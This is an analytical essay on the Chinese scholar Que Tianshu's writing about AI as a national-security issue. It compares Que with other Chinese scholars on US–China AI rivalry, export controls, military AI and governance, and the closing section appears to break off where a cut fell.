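# Que Tianshu on Artificial Intelligence and US–China Technology Rivalry

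## Que Tianshu's work and the case for AI as a matter of national security

Que Tianshu (阙天舒) is a Chinese scholar who has written on artificial intelligence as a question of national security. Que's article 《人工智能时代背景下的国家安全治理：应用范式、风险识别与路径选择》 appeared in the first 2020 issue of 国际安全研究, a Chinese journal of international security. The title translates roughly as "National security governance in the age of AI: patterns of application, identification of risks and choice of path". National security governance is how a state identifies and manages threats to its security, including those that technology creates. Que co-wrote the article, so the claims credited to Que here are also those of the co-authors. They come from the article's published summary, which is a single dense paragraph.

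Much Chinese writing on AI and power focuses on the rivalry between China and the United States. Both governments pursue it with policy instruments such as funding, regulation, procurement and sanctions. Some of these are technology controls, which restrict a rival's access to technology through export limits, investment screening or blacklists. A government can also join others in a technology alliance to coordinate research, supply chains, controls or standards. These measures cannot completely block access to a technology. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has released the trained parameters, and a developer that is behind can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

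### Why AI counts as national power

Cai and Wang (2026) write in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power") that AI has become a core variable in national competitiveness and great-power competition, but they assert this more than they argue for it. Scholars at Huaqiao University, in *A Reshaped World?*, offer a mechanism that connects leadership in AI with the distribution of power between states. The leading state gets more say over technical standards, the agreed specifications for products and systems, which can favour whoever writes them. Its productivity can also grow faster, and it gains more control over information.

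Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("AI and international relations in the next ten years"), worked out the mechanism in more detail at almost the same time as Que. Huang cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will add about $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, including $7 trillion in China and $3.7 trillion in North America. Huang also counts large bodies of data among the strategic resources of state power, because they record a society's life in detail and governments base major decisions on them, so a rival who obtained them could do great harm. Chips, algorithms and data all demand heavy investment, and chips and algorithms improve very quickly, so Huang expects something close to a winner-takes-all contest, in which countries that fall behind suffer in politics and culture as well as in trade and war. This last step is the weakest, because fast improvement widens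 a lead only if the followers cannot copy, and open-weight models and distillation both make copying cheaper.

Huang expects armed forces to use AI to analyse intelligence, help commanders decide, and run weapons that search for a target, judge the threat, strike and assess the damage without human intervention. One example is a plan by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA for a swarm of at least 250 robots that a small unit could direct in a city. Huang argues that AI beats people when both sides have full information and the rules are fixed, as in the board game Go. Neither condition holds in war, so Huang thinks the advantage will go to armies that combine people and machines well.

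AI power may belong to companies more than to nations. Huang points out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were ahead of governments in research and control of data, and expects AI to give such companies more power to interfere in the affairs of states. A country can therefore lead in AI while its government loses authority. Whether the state or the company becomes stronger depends on domestic law and politics, which counts of chips or papers do not measure.

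Chinese doctrine makes it easy to treat a question of power as a question of security. The holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), official since 2014, counts political, economic, technological and other fields as parts of national security, so almost any large effect of AI qualifies. Qi Haotian (2023), in *国家安全系统理论刍议* ("Preliminary thoughts on a systems theory of national security"), works within the doctrine and recognizes the risk in its breadth. Qi treats national security as a complex adaptive system, whose parts keep adjusting to each other, and warns against the two extremes of failing to intervene where intervention is needed and chasing absolute security.

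### What the 2020 article argues

Que starts from the claim that AI and national security are structurally related and affect each other. AI gives a state more effective ways to protect itself in traditional security (chiefly military threats), in non-traditional security (such as terrorism and cyberattacks), and where the two overlap. Que attributes this gain to 进化赋能, roughly "empowerment through evolution", but does not explain the phrase in the summary. Huang also uses the word "evolution", for AI systems' ability to improve by learning, and gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It began with only the rules and played 4.9 million practice games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. If Que means something similar, the point is that AI security tools, unlike a fence or a radar, improve with use.

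Que writes that applications of AI may go beyond what people expected, and that a state using AI for its security therefore easily runs into contradictions. Que names three: between domain and effectiveness, between performance and reliability, and between competition and stability.

These labels are terse, and interpreting them takes some guessing. "Domain and effectiveness" probably concerns systems that work well in one field and badly in another; Huang's contrast between Go and war would be an example. There was good evidence by 2020 of the tension between performance and reliability. At GeekPwn, a 2017 security contest, hackers defeated face recognition and voiceprint, fingerprint and iris checks, which a border post or police force might rely on. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up obscenities and racism from its users within 24 hours of its launch. Both examples are Huang's,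 not Que's, and they are small, but they show that a system can perform impressively and still fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

Competition over AI can undermine stability even when the technology works as intended. One state adopts AI to make itself safer, its rivals see a growing threat and do the same, and all of them may end up less secure. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Huang thought a new arms race over military AI had already begun.

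Que argues that as AI becomes embedded, it upsets the balance of power and changes the security landscape, making severe shocks to national security highly likely. These shocks would affect the stability of competition between states, the orderliness of social governance, and the stability of the technology's own use. Que adds that the risks have gradually begun to appear, and ends with what the summary calls a technology-security paradox. Que sees a full assessment of the opportunities and challenges that AI brings to national security governance as the key to resolving it.

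The summary is only a short paragraph, so it understandably gives no cases or figures for any of these steps, but its reasoning is clear enough to test. The claim about reliability is stronger than the one about the balance of power, because a few failures are enough to support it and such failures exist. Supporting the claim about the balance of power would take much more evidence.

### What Que argues and what Que assumes

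Que argues that AI creates tensions in national security governance. The summary assumes that AI upsets the balance of forces, and the worst of the predicted shocks depend on this being true.

Huang, writing from very similar premises, did not accept it, and held that AI could not for the time being change the basic distribution of military power, because the number and quality of nuclear weapons and their carriers still decide how strong a great power is. Huang argued that better AI would help an attacker choose its moment and hit its targets more precisely, but that precision adds little to a weapon of mass destruction. Huang saw no essential difference between such a weapon missing by a millimetre and missing by a kilometre. The attacker must also expect retaliation, in Huang's view, because the defender's warning systems react within seconds. Huang added that even if interception and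 retaliation both failed, the environmental effects of a large nuclear war would ruin the attacker too.

The point about precision holds for cities but not for missile silos, which engineers harden so that a distant explosion leaves the missile usable. A state that could find and hit all of its rival's launchers would have changed the balance a great deal, and AI that speeds up the search for launchers would bring a state closer to that ability. Huang's conclusion is therefore less secure than it looks, though an attacker would still fear retaliation if it had any doubt that it had found every launcher.

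Huang did expect AI to affect relations between strong and weak states. Heavy casualties and high costs had restrained the United States and European powers since the end of the Cold War, and by lowering both, AI would make wars against small countries more tempting. Weak states and terrorists would then want nuclear weapons more, for asymmetric revenge. If that is right, Que's imbalance of forces would appear first between great powers and small ones, and only later, if at all, between the United States and China. The summary does not distinguish these two cases, although this is the most important distinction for the US–China rivalry.

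Later scholarship has not settled the matter. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"), reviewed the theoretical and policy disputes over whether military AI undermines international stability. They found competing proposals to borrow from the experience of arms control, ban lethal autonomous weapons outright, or set norms for how the technology develops, and concluded that none could dominate in the short term.

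Competition also need not end in instability. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), Cai challenges the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. Cai agrees that AI strengthens military, economic and governing capacity, which intensifies the struggle for power. But AI also deepens economic and security interdependence and connects researchers across borders, and Cai thinks these ties restrain conflict. Que describes a tension between competition and stability that allows for such restraints, but does not identify any.

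The remedy also assumes that a thorough assessment of the risks would help reduce them. It would help with performance and reliability, since a government can test a system, learn where it fails and decide not to deploy it there. It would do much less for competition and stability. A government may understand that an arms race makes everyone less safe and still join it, because it cannot guarantee what its rival will do. That problem calls for agreements, verification or some form of restraint that the other side can observe. Que's title refers to a choice of paths, but the summary mainly emphasizes assessment.

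Que also writes as if the state controlled the tools. On this account, AI gives national security better mechanisms, and the risks arise as the state uses them. Huang's companies hardly fit this account. If private firms own the best systems and most of the data, a government that wants Que's benefits has to buy those systems, regulate their owners or build its own, and the assessment should include the dependence or cost that each option creates.

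### Does Que examine the security framing or adopt it?

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. The concept directs attention to who calls AI a security matter, to whom, and what they want the audience to accept, rather than to the danger itself. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examines official Chinese discourse and argues that the central government is securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

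By that test, Que adopts the framing. If the relation between AI and national security is structural, it arises from the technology and from what states need, whether or not anyone argues for it. Que's summary does not discuss who presents AI as a security matter, to whom, or who gains when it becomes one. It lists social order among the things at risk without arguing that disorder caused by AI is a problem of national security rather than one for ordinary regulators or the courts. The holistic national security concept makes that argument unnecessary in China, but readers who do not share the doctrine will want to see the argument made.

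The evidence does not show that the article was a product of the campaign, although Zeng thinks intellectuals are among the groups the government wants to mobilise. Zeng's thesis concerns the central government's purposes and cannot explain why one scholar took up a subject. Que also sees part of the danger in the state's own use of AI, an odd emphasis for a text meant only to rally support. Similar official warnings came later. In November 2023 China's Ministry of State Security published an article on AI and national security that listed risks of data theft and cyberattack as well as risks to economic and military security, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

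Que's summary meets only half of the strict definition of securitisation. Que presents AI as a source of severe shocks to national security but calls for assessment and governance, which are ordinary state functions, rather than exceptional measures. Perhaps the word "security" now covers so many fields in China that it no longer marks anything as exceptional, and Que is simply using the discipline's normal vocabulary. Or the broad security doctrine may have made exceptional treatment so routine that nobody needs to ask for it. Que's wording is compatible with both explanations, though the second is more troubling.

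In *人工智能与国家安全* ("AI and national security"), Li Yan (2024), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, uses 安全化, the usual translation of "securitisation", to mean something close to the opposite of what Zeng means. Zeng studies securitisation as a political act. Li separates understanding why AI affects national security from the practical work of protecting it, and uses 安全化 for the practical work, which Li recommends and describes as designing and controlling a process that leads to greater capacity. Que's article, which covers applications, risks and paths in sequence, is much closer to Li's approach.

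Framing AI as a security issue is not peculiar to China. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the same concept to the United States, analysing twenty-five speech acts to find out what drives this framing and how it affects policy. A government may have political reasons for calling AI a threat and still be right, so showing that Que shares the official framing does not refute Que's claims. The framing matters most where the evidence is weakest. Hackers broke the biometric checks at GeekPwn regardless of how the problem is framed, but the claim that AI is already tipping the balance of forces depends much more on a reader's readiness to see the technology as a threat.

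## Que's account of US AI strategy

A few months after the article on national security, Que and Zhang Jiteng published 《美国人工智能战略新动向及其全球影响》 ("New developments in US AI strategy and their global impact") in the third 2020 issue of 外交评论, a Chinese journal of foreign affairs. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, cite it in 《美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响》 ("The trend towards AI in US military strategy and its effects"). They cite it for the claim that, since the Obama administration, the United States has seen AI as the technology that leads innovation and institutional change in its armed forces.

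The claim comes from the third page of a thirty-five-page article, so it is probably a premise rather than a finding. Liu and Li list the article among studies of AI in national development, separately from studies of military planning, which suggests that Que and Zhang covered more than the armed forces. But one cited claim is not enough to establish what Que thinks of American technology controls, standards, alliances or intelligence work. Other Chinese scholars have written about all of these, but their views are not evidence of Que's.

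### When the military turn began

Que and Zhang's date is fairly accurate. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, Obama's defence secretary, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he hoped would become a third "offset" strategy. An offset uses superior technology to make up for a rival's strengths, usually its numbers, as American planners had done first with nuclear weapons and then with precision weapons. Liu and Li count AI among the technologies that Hagel's plan favoured.

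Institutional change took longer. The Pentagon created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, under Trump, and the National Security Commission on AI began advising the president and Congress later that year. Liu and Li themselves date the reshaping of US military strategy around AI to 2017.

The three-year difference over when the turn began affects how to explain it. If it began in 2017, when Trump complained in his National Security Strategy that rivals had weakened American economic and military power, it looks like a response to China and Russia. An earlier start under Obama looks more like habit, and Liu and Li do describe a long American tradition of expecting technology to decide wars. They list the tradition, the rivalry and the technology itself as causes without saying which matters most. Perhaps tradition made AI attractive, and rivalry brought the new offices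 and much of the money. In that case, better relations with China would slow the programme without ending it.

### Military AI and intelligence work

Liu and Li think the Pentagon wants AI in order to win a competition between great powers. Its plans for joint all-domain command and control would connect the sensors and combat units of every service in one AI network, so that one service could strike targets another had found.

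Their evidence on funding is weaker than it looks. The 2023 defence budget included a record $130.1 billion for research and development, $18.1 billion more than the year before, but that sum covers research of every kind. In 2018 DARPA announced the AI Next programme, promising a little over $2 billion across several years for more than fifty projects. The number of projects is a better sign of priority. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, said in 2021 that the Pentagon was developing more than 600 AI projects. The government also set up four new offices for military or intelligence AI between 2018 and 2023, one of which absorbed the four-year-old Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. This may reflect urgency or disappointment with the earlier arrangements.

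Liu and Li also write that precision could reduce accidental civilian deaths, and deaths among the attacker's own soldiers, to zero. Their examples do not support this. They cite the American drone that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 and the 700 Switchblade attack drones the United States later sent to Ukraine. They also cite Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite internet service and of face recognition from the company Clearview AI. Only the face recognition clearly uses AI, and none of the examples shows that civilians were safe.

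According to Liu and Li, US intelligence agencies use AI to cope with more data than analysts can read and to keep watch on China. They describe a tool called Entropy, which helps analysts counter information warfare, and a prototype called Smart Sensors, which processes video on board a drone to identify threats. But most of their evidence concerns organisation. The CIA created a China Mission Center and a technology centre in October 2021, and the Defense Intelligence Agency formed its own China group a year later. These changes are stronger evidence of a focus on China than of a reliance on AI. The United States also shares intelligence about China with its Five Eyes partners and with Japan and Germany.

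Later events support Que and Zhang on continuity. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), by CGAIG, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, notes that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum of October 2024. Biden had ordered the earlier memorandum a year before its release, to make sure that soldiers and intelligence officers used AI safely, ethically and effectively. Both parties therefore want the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI, but they differ over the conditions.

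It is less certain how far the conditions have loosened. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage in the China–US AI contest under Trump 2.0"), describe the policy of Trump's second term as "de-ethicised", with innovation first and as little regulation as possible. Yet three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing what advanced AI can do in cyberattack and defence, which suggests that his administration still has some interest in safety.

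### What military AI does to stability

The United States justifies its pursuit of military AI as defensive. In a 2019 strategy, the Pentagon warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI could erode American advantages and upset a free and open international order. By this reasoning, if a rival is going to build AI weapons anyway, holding back only gives it a lead.

Chinese critics reply that the American effort makes everyone less safe, including the United States. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in US armaments on China–US strategic stability"), accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones. They fear this would tempt one side to strike first in a crisis and feed an arms race between crises, with each side knowing less about what the other has.

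Liu and Li go further than Huang, who thought nuclear weapons would still decide how strong a great power is. They argue that AI weakens nuclear deterrence because a victim might be unable to trace a surprise attack by autonomous weapons, and a state cannot threaten to retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. This is plausible for cyberattacks or a handful of small drones, but much less so for an attack big enough to disarm a nuclear power, because very few states could mount one and the victim would know which they were. Ding and Jiang's fear of a hasty first strike seems more serious than this worry about untraceable attacks.

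Liu and Li call the competition in military AI winner-takes-all, but they also say that AI lets a weaker side offset a stronger one's larger forces, as they think Ukraine has done against Russia. Both claims could be true if the leader extends its lead over other great powers while small states get better at resisting invasion. But Ukraine also had a large supply of Western weapons and intelligence, so the war cannot show how much of its resistance was due to AI.

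### Technology controls as a form of war

Liu and Li say little about technology controls, which are central to Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye's *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("Strategy of US tech-war toward China", 2025). Cai and Wang argue that Washington now conducts technology competition as a kind of war in order to preserve its hegemony, and they trace this to fear of decline. China's economy grew from about 40 per cent of America's in 2010 to 64 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, its annual patent applications rose from 391,000 to 1.68 million, while America's rose from 490,000 to 598,000. The economic figures are stronger evidence than the patent counts, which include many worthless applications.

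Cai and Wang Biye borrow four strategies from writers on military coercion, chiefly Robert Pape and Thomas Schelling, and match American policies to each:

- Attrition wears down a rival's resources. Washington screens Chinese investment in the United States, limits American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and obstructs scientific exchange. Under its China Initiative, the Justice Department drew more than 162 people and organisations into charges of theft or spying and won convictions against 45 people.
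- Punishment inflicts pain until the rival loses the will to go on. Here it means closing markets. American regulators turned down China Mobile's application for a licence after eight years and put Huawei, ZTE and other equipment makers on a blacklist. Huawei's sales in the Americas fell from 52.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 35.4 billion in 2023.
- Denial weakens the rival's ability to fight, and export controls are the main means. Congress extended them to emerging technologies in 2018. In 2024 the government withdrew the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei, after Huawei had launched a laptop with an Intel chip designed to run AI.
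- Risk creates a situation that might escalate out of control, so that the rival gives way. Cai and Wang Biye place technology alliances here.

The scheme brings some order to a confusing set of laws and lists, but it fits some of them better than others. Punishment and risk are ways of making an opponent concede something, and Cai and Wang Biye do not name a concession that Washington wants. The aim they ascribe to it, slowing China down and widening the gap, does not require China's consent. Denial describes that aim well, and most of the other measures also seem to work by denial. An alliance that cuts off a supplier, for example, works because the supply stops, whether or not anyone in Beijing fears escalation. If the controls are denial, China has little to offer in exchange for lifting them, whereas it could bargain away controls meant to coerce it.

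They also stretch the metaphor when they count research funding, science teaching and clean energy tax credits as the defensive half of the war, because governments adopt these policies even when they have no rival in mind.

American officials say the purpose of the restrictions is security, not hegemony. They point to China's policy of military–civil fusion, under which civilian firms help to modernise the army, and conclude that a chip sold to a company may end up in military use. Cai and Wang Biye answer that Washington also restricts civilian technology that is not sensitive. The laptop chips support their argument, since an office computer seems to have little military value, but advanced AI chips can train targeting systems as well as chatbots, which supports the American case. American writers do not always separate the two purposes either. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of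 China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls leadership in AI essential to national security, global stability and economic strength. Someone who believes that will see any Chinese advance as a threat, and will find little difference between seeking security and seeking hegemony.

### Standards and alliances

According to Cai and Wang Biye, the United States wants to write technical standards as well as own the technology. A country that sets a standard early wins customers, who then find it expensive to switch, and later entrants have to follow the standard already in place. Western critics complain that the Chinese government is too involved in the country's standards work. Cai and Wang Biye call this complaint a distortion, and say that American companies keep control of an international standards body by having their own executives chair it. Their own examples suggest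 a more even contest. Huawei has great influence over communications standards, and a representative of China Mobile is the lead rapporteur of a project on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

In *The R&D Support System for Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Wang Lijun (2026) of the China National Institute of Standardization describes how laws, executive orders, strategies, agency rules and technical standards form a single framework for American AI. Liu and Li also discuss political norms. In February 2023 the United States issued a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague, and three months later it agreed with the European Union on definitions of 65 AI terms. Liu and Li interpret both as attempts to gain more influence over international rules.

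The two accounts cover some of the same alliances but emphasise different aspects of them. Liu and Li emphasise systems that work together. In September 2020 the Pentagon started an AI Partnership for Defense with Britain, France, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others, and NATO adopted an AI strategy a year later. Cai and Wang Biye emphasise encirclement, citing the Quad's technology working groups (the United States, Japan, India and Australia), a four-member group on semiconductors, and a minerals partnership meant to reduce dependence on China. Both accounts cite AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between the United States, Australia and Britain.

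Membership is consistent with both accounts, because an ally can want compatible equipment and also want to contain China. The content of the agreements is better evidence. A shared system for finding targets would be useful against any enemy, whereas a supply agreement designed to avoid Chinese minerals is directed only at China.

### From restricting technology to exporting it

Just before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration announced a Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could obtain the means to build advanced AI. Cai and Wang Biye treat it as the latest step in containing China. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a diplomatic backlash from allies placed in the second tier. R Street explains the rule as an attempt to stay ahead of China in the short term, perhaps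 until the first artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most intellectual work). But the strategy also needed other countries to build on American AI, and the rule made that harder.

The second Trump administration put exports first. Xiao (2025) recounts in *Behind America's New AI Policy* that the administration published an AI action plan in July 2025 and that Trump signed three executive orders on the same occasion, one of them on technology exports. Xiao sees the same goals as under Biden, namely technological leadership and victory in a global competition. Cai and Wang Yibo count the American AI Exports Program, which existed by 2026, among the policies that define Trump's second-term strategy.

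The clearest example is the multibillion-dollar American agreements for AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Li Yaqi (2025) discusses them in *From "Gulf Deals" to an International Framework*, using a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Li sees a move from Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy, which strictly protected a small number of technologies, towards a more outward-looking strategy.

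Writing early in 2025, Cai and Wang Biye did not foresee this. They expected Trump to tighten investment screening, market closures and export controls and to deepen the technology alliances. Their war strategies explain the Gulf agreements poorly, because arming neutral countries is not a way to deny weapons to an enemy. Their account of standards explains the agreements much better. A Gulf state that builds its data centres around American chips and software will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones. The action plan also links adoption to standards, predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Washington loses some control under the agreements, because chips are harder to monitor in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia.

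### Whether the controls work

Export controls work best on things that are hard to make and easy to count, which describes advanced chips but not the outputs of an AI model. Distillation, which relies on those outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

It is hard to tell how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, but either answer reflects poorly on the controls. If the share is large, Chinese developers have found a way around them. If it is small, China is catching up mostly on its own strength, which the controls were supposed to prevent. Still, a narrower gap does not prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have closed altogether. Distillation also counts against Cai and Wang Biye's prediction that American pressure would make China innovate for itself and depend less on American technology,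 since a developer that learns from an American model still depends on that technology.

Closing the American market has become harder too. Guancha.cn, a Chinese news site, reported that the second Trump administration has considered banning Chinese large models outright. A ban would probably work where the government is the customer or can inspect the system. Elsewhere, open-weight models would be much harder to keep out than Huawei's equipment was. Regulators could stop the equipment at a port or refuse it a licence, but a company can copy a model's parameters in an afternoon and run them on its own computers without telling anyone.

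The controls also hurt the United States, though Cai and Wang Biye support this part of their case badly. They say restrictions on visas and research have driven scientists away, citing a net inflow of 4.4 million researchers in 2018 and a net outflow of about 4,000 in 2021. The first number cannot be right and is probably a unit error. They argue more soundly that a company barred from selling to China loses revenue it could have spent on research, and that its Chinese customers then have a reason to find another supplier.

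## What Que recommends for China, and how other Chinese scholars differ

Judging by the summary of the 2020 article on national security, Que advises China to fully assess AI's opportunities and risks, which Que calls the key to the technology-security paradox. Of Que's worries, this advice best addresses the one about reliability, but it is too general to act on. An official would need to know which agency should do the assessment, which systems it should cover, and how bad a result must be before the government stops a deployment.

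China also has to decide how much of its chip supply to make itself, which international rules to support, which partners to seek and how fast to arm. There is no firm evidence of Que's position on any of these questions. The one claim known from the article on US strategy contains no advice for China. Other Chinese scholars do take positions, and comparing them with Que shows how much a government would still have to decide after finishing its assessment.

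### What an assessment would have to find

Qi Haotian comes closest to supplying a method. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025) argues that AI relations between states are too mixed to sort into competition and cooperation, and instead sorts them by how high the risk is and how easy it is to identify. Military systems, critical infrastructure and sensitive data carry high risk because losses there can be large and immediate, while commercial and social services carry less. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, but complicated interactions and slow, indirect effects are not. Together, the two criteria give four kinds of relationship: regulation and control, joint development, confrontation in a race, and cautious isolation.

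Que and Qi both start from risk, but Que asks how AI affects a state's own security, while Qi asks what sort of relationship two states can have. Qi's second property is a problem for Que, because an assessment will mostly find the risks that are easy to see, such as a face-recognition gate that lets the wrong person through. The worst shocks Que predicts come from a changing balance of power, which is slow, indirect and hard to measure, so a government could assess its systems carefully and still miss this danger.

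Qi adds that states often disagree about how large a risk is, so some are more willing than others to cooperate or take precautions. Even a perfect Chinese assessment would therefore do little to resolve disputes with Washington if the Americans had reached a different answer in their own. The dispute over chips is partly of this kind, since American officials see possible military uses for products that Chinese critics consider civilian.

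Neither side is being unreasonable. Cai Cuihong points out that progress in transport, medical imaging or logistics can be turned to reconnaissance and targeting at little cost. This is also a problem for Qi's categories, because the same model may be low risk or high risk depending on who is using it.

### Building at home

Cai Cuihong's first recommendation is that China become more self-reliant by continuing to develop chips, large models and data platforms that it controls, and by investing across the whole system rather than relying on a single breakthrough. Cai cites figures showing how far China trails the United States. According to a US Federal Reserve report of October 2025, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had about 14 per cent. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly twelve times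 China's $9.3 billion.

Cai also reports that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones on important benchmarks by the end of 2024. If so, China's large deficit in computing power did not produce an equally large deficit in performance. That gives China less reason to panic, but it still needs chips, both to train models and to run them for millions of users.

Lu and Cai Yue describe Chinese policy as already moving in this direction. China set up a national AI fund in January 2025 to support domestic models, chips and computing centres. Later that year, nearly ten leading chip and model companies formed an alliance to agree common standards for their hardware and software. Lu and Cai Yue put more weight than Cai Cuihong on open-source development, which they call China's most workable way around American restrictions. Developers abroad improve the models, which can be shared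 without passing through customs. They count more than ten thousand models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

They overstate the case when they write that open distribution naturally avoids the embargo on chips. It avoids controls on the finished model, but chips matter as much as ever for training it.

Que's diagnosis could support developing AI faster or more slowly. China should hurry if the main danger is that a rival will upset the balance of power, but it should hold back until it has tested its AI systems if the main danger is that they fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Que sees both dangers, and an assessment would describe them without establishing which matters more.

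### Regulating AI inside China

China has rules that resemble Que's advice, including interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Cai Cuihong describes a system in which companies register their algorithms with the authorities, who review content and ethics. But the measures cover services offered to the public, so a company's chatbot has to pass a review that a security agency's internal tool does not. This leaves out part of the danger Que describes, which comes from the state using AI for its own security.

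Cai gives a reason for testing AI that goes beyond Que's, arguing that testing, unlike an arms build-up, need not create a security dilemma. When a country makes its AI models more transparent and easier to control, or has testers attack them to find weaknesses, its rival has less reason to fear an accident or misread what the models are for, so this work would reduce tension between them.

This argument is good when applied to civilian models but much weaker for military ones, because the rival must see the results to be reassured, and no army will publish a list of the ways to defeat its targeting system. Greater reliability also makes a weapon more effective, so the rival may worry less about accidents but more about losing.

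### Writing rules and finding partners

Cai Cuihong wants China to move faster on AI standards, ethics and governance, working through the United Nations, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad) and developing countries. Lu and Cai Yue similarly advise China to keep strengthening its own technology while proposing rules that are inclusive and practical.

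Some of this has begun. Lu and Cai Yue list a plan at the United Nations to give developing countries open-source models and training, a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and data-centre projects with Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates also signed up for American AI infrastructure, so at least one partner has not felt obliged to choose between the two countries. But rich Gulf states can afford to buy from both sides. A poor country that builds its public services around a free Chinese model may find it much harder to switch later, which is presumably part of the attraction for China.

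Que's worry about instability between states might equally lead Que to support common rules or a bloc strong enough to balance the American one. The summary of the 2020 article does not make clear which.

### Can China want both advantage and shared rules?

Lu and Cai Yue say openly that China should use its governance proposals to gain a "normative advantage". This gives American officials a reason to distrust the proposals. The US government invites the same suspicion when it calls its own standards neutral.

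Whether China's aims are consistent depends on the kind of rule it seeks. It can seek both self-reliance and a hotline, because a hotline helps both sides in a crisis and leaves them free to compete as hard as they like the rest of the time. A technical standard that favours Chinese suppliers benefits China by disadvantaging others, so China will find it harder to seek that advantage and also expect its main rival to adopt the standard.

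Lu and Cai Yue go some way towards this distinction by proposing different arrangements for different fields. They would have the two countries manage their competition in basic research, work together on studying risks, look for complementary strengths in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis management in security. Their more detailed suggestions are the most practical advice that any of these scholars offer:

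- a regular channel between senior officials, modelled on the Cold War hotline, for use when one side misreads the other
- agreed red lines on deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks
- compatible methods for evaluating safety and testing models

They also suggest joint research on generative AI and brain-like computing, as an academic bridge between hostile governments. This seems the least likely of their proposals to happen, because each government badly wants to lead in these fields. They note that nearly 40 per cent of American AI research in 2023 involved international collaboration, and that the share has since fallen markedly. But they point out that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft Research kept working together through Trump's first term, so such ties can survive considerable political hostility.

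The same tension creates a different problem for Cai Cuihong, who calls the relationship "symbiotic competition", a phrase *The Economist* had used in reviewing Niall Ferguson's account of Chinese and American finance. The two countries compete inside one economic and technical system, and neither can push too hard without damaging something it needs. But Cai advises China to depend less on that system. If China makes all its own chips, an American embargo will hurt it less, and the United States will have less to lose by imposing one. Self-reliance would therefore weaken one of the restraints that Cai relies on to prevent conflict.

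A reasonable reply is that some Chinese self-reliance might make the relationship more even and therefore steadier. By Cai's figures, the United States and its allies control more than 90 per cent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and dependence that lopsided gives one side leverage more than it restrains both. But I expect China would have trouble stopping at a balanced level of dependence, because a government afraid of being cut off has no obvious reason to settle for one.

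Cai's third recommendation, by contrast, is that China should contribute more to open-source projects, model evaluation and international research papers, partly so that foreigners can see what it is doing and are less likely to misjudge it. Cai admits that political rivalry also affects these communities. They are probably too weak to replace the restraint that trade provides.

Que recognises a tension between competition and stability but does not explain in the summary how China should resolve it.

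### Arming while asking for arms control

Ding and Jiang want China to build up its AI-enabled fighting capacity so that it can defend itself if necessary. But they also want it to promote a global framework for governing AI weapons and to look for common ground with the United States.

If American military AI feeds an arms race, as they argue, Chinese military AI would presumably do the same, even if Beijing meant it only for defence. Their best reply is that a state with nothing to give up has little influence in arms negotiations. That was often true of nuclear weapons, but Cai Cuihong notes that the two sides in the Cold War could use satellites and treaty inspections to check warheads and launchers, whereas nobody can reliably judge a rival's AI model from outside. Its training data and design are hidden, and its abilities may surprise even its makers.

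A treaty limiting the capabilities of military AI would therefore be very hard to enforce. Rules of conduct look more promising, because a state can see whether its rival reports an accident, answers a hotline or sends autonomous drones towards a border, even if it cannot inspect the software. Ding and Jiang ask for norms of behaviour. Que shares their fear that competition will cause instability, but there is no evidence that Que shares their view on building up Chinese forces.

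### The 2026 agreement to talk

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had already reached an understanding on AI risks in San Francisco in 2023. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in May 2024, and the leaders confirmed in Lima that November that they should stay in contact. In 2025, Lu and Cai Yue wrote that official cooperation would be extremely difficult in Trump's second term, and they put more hope in scholars and companies.

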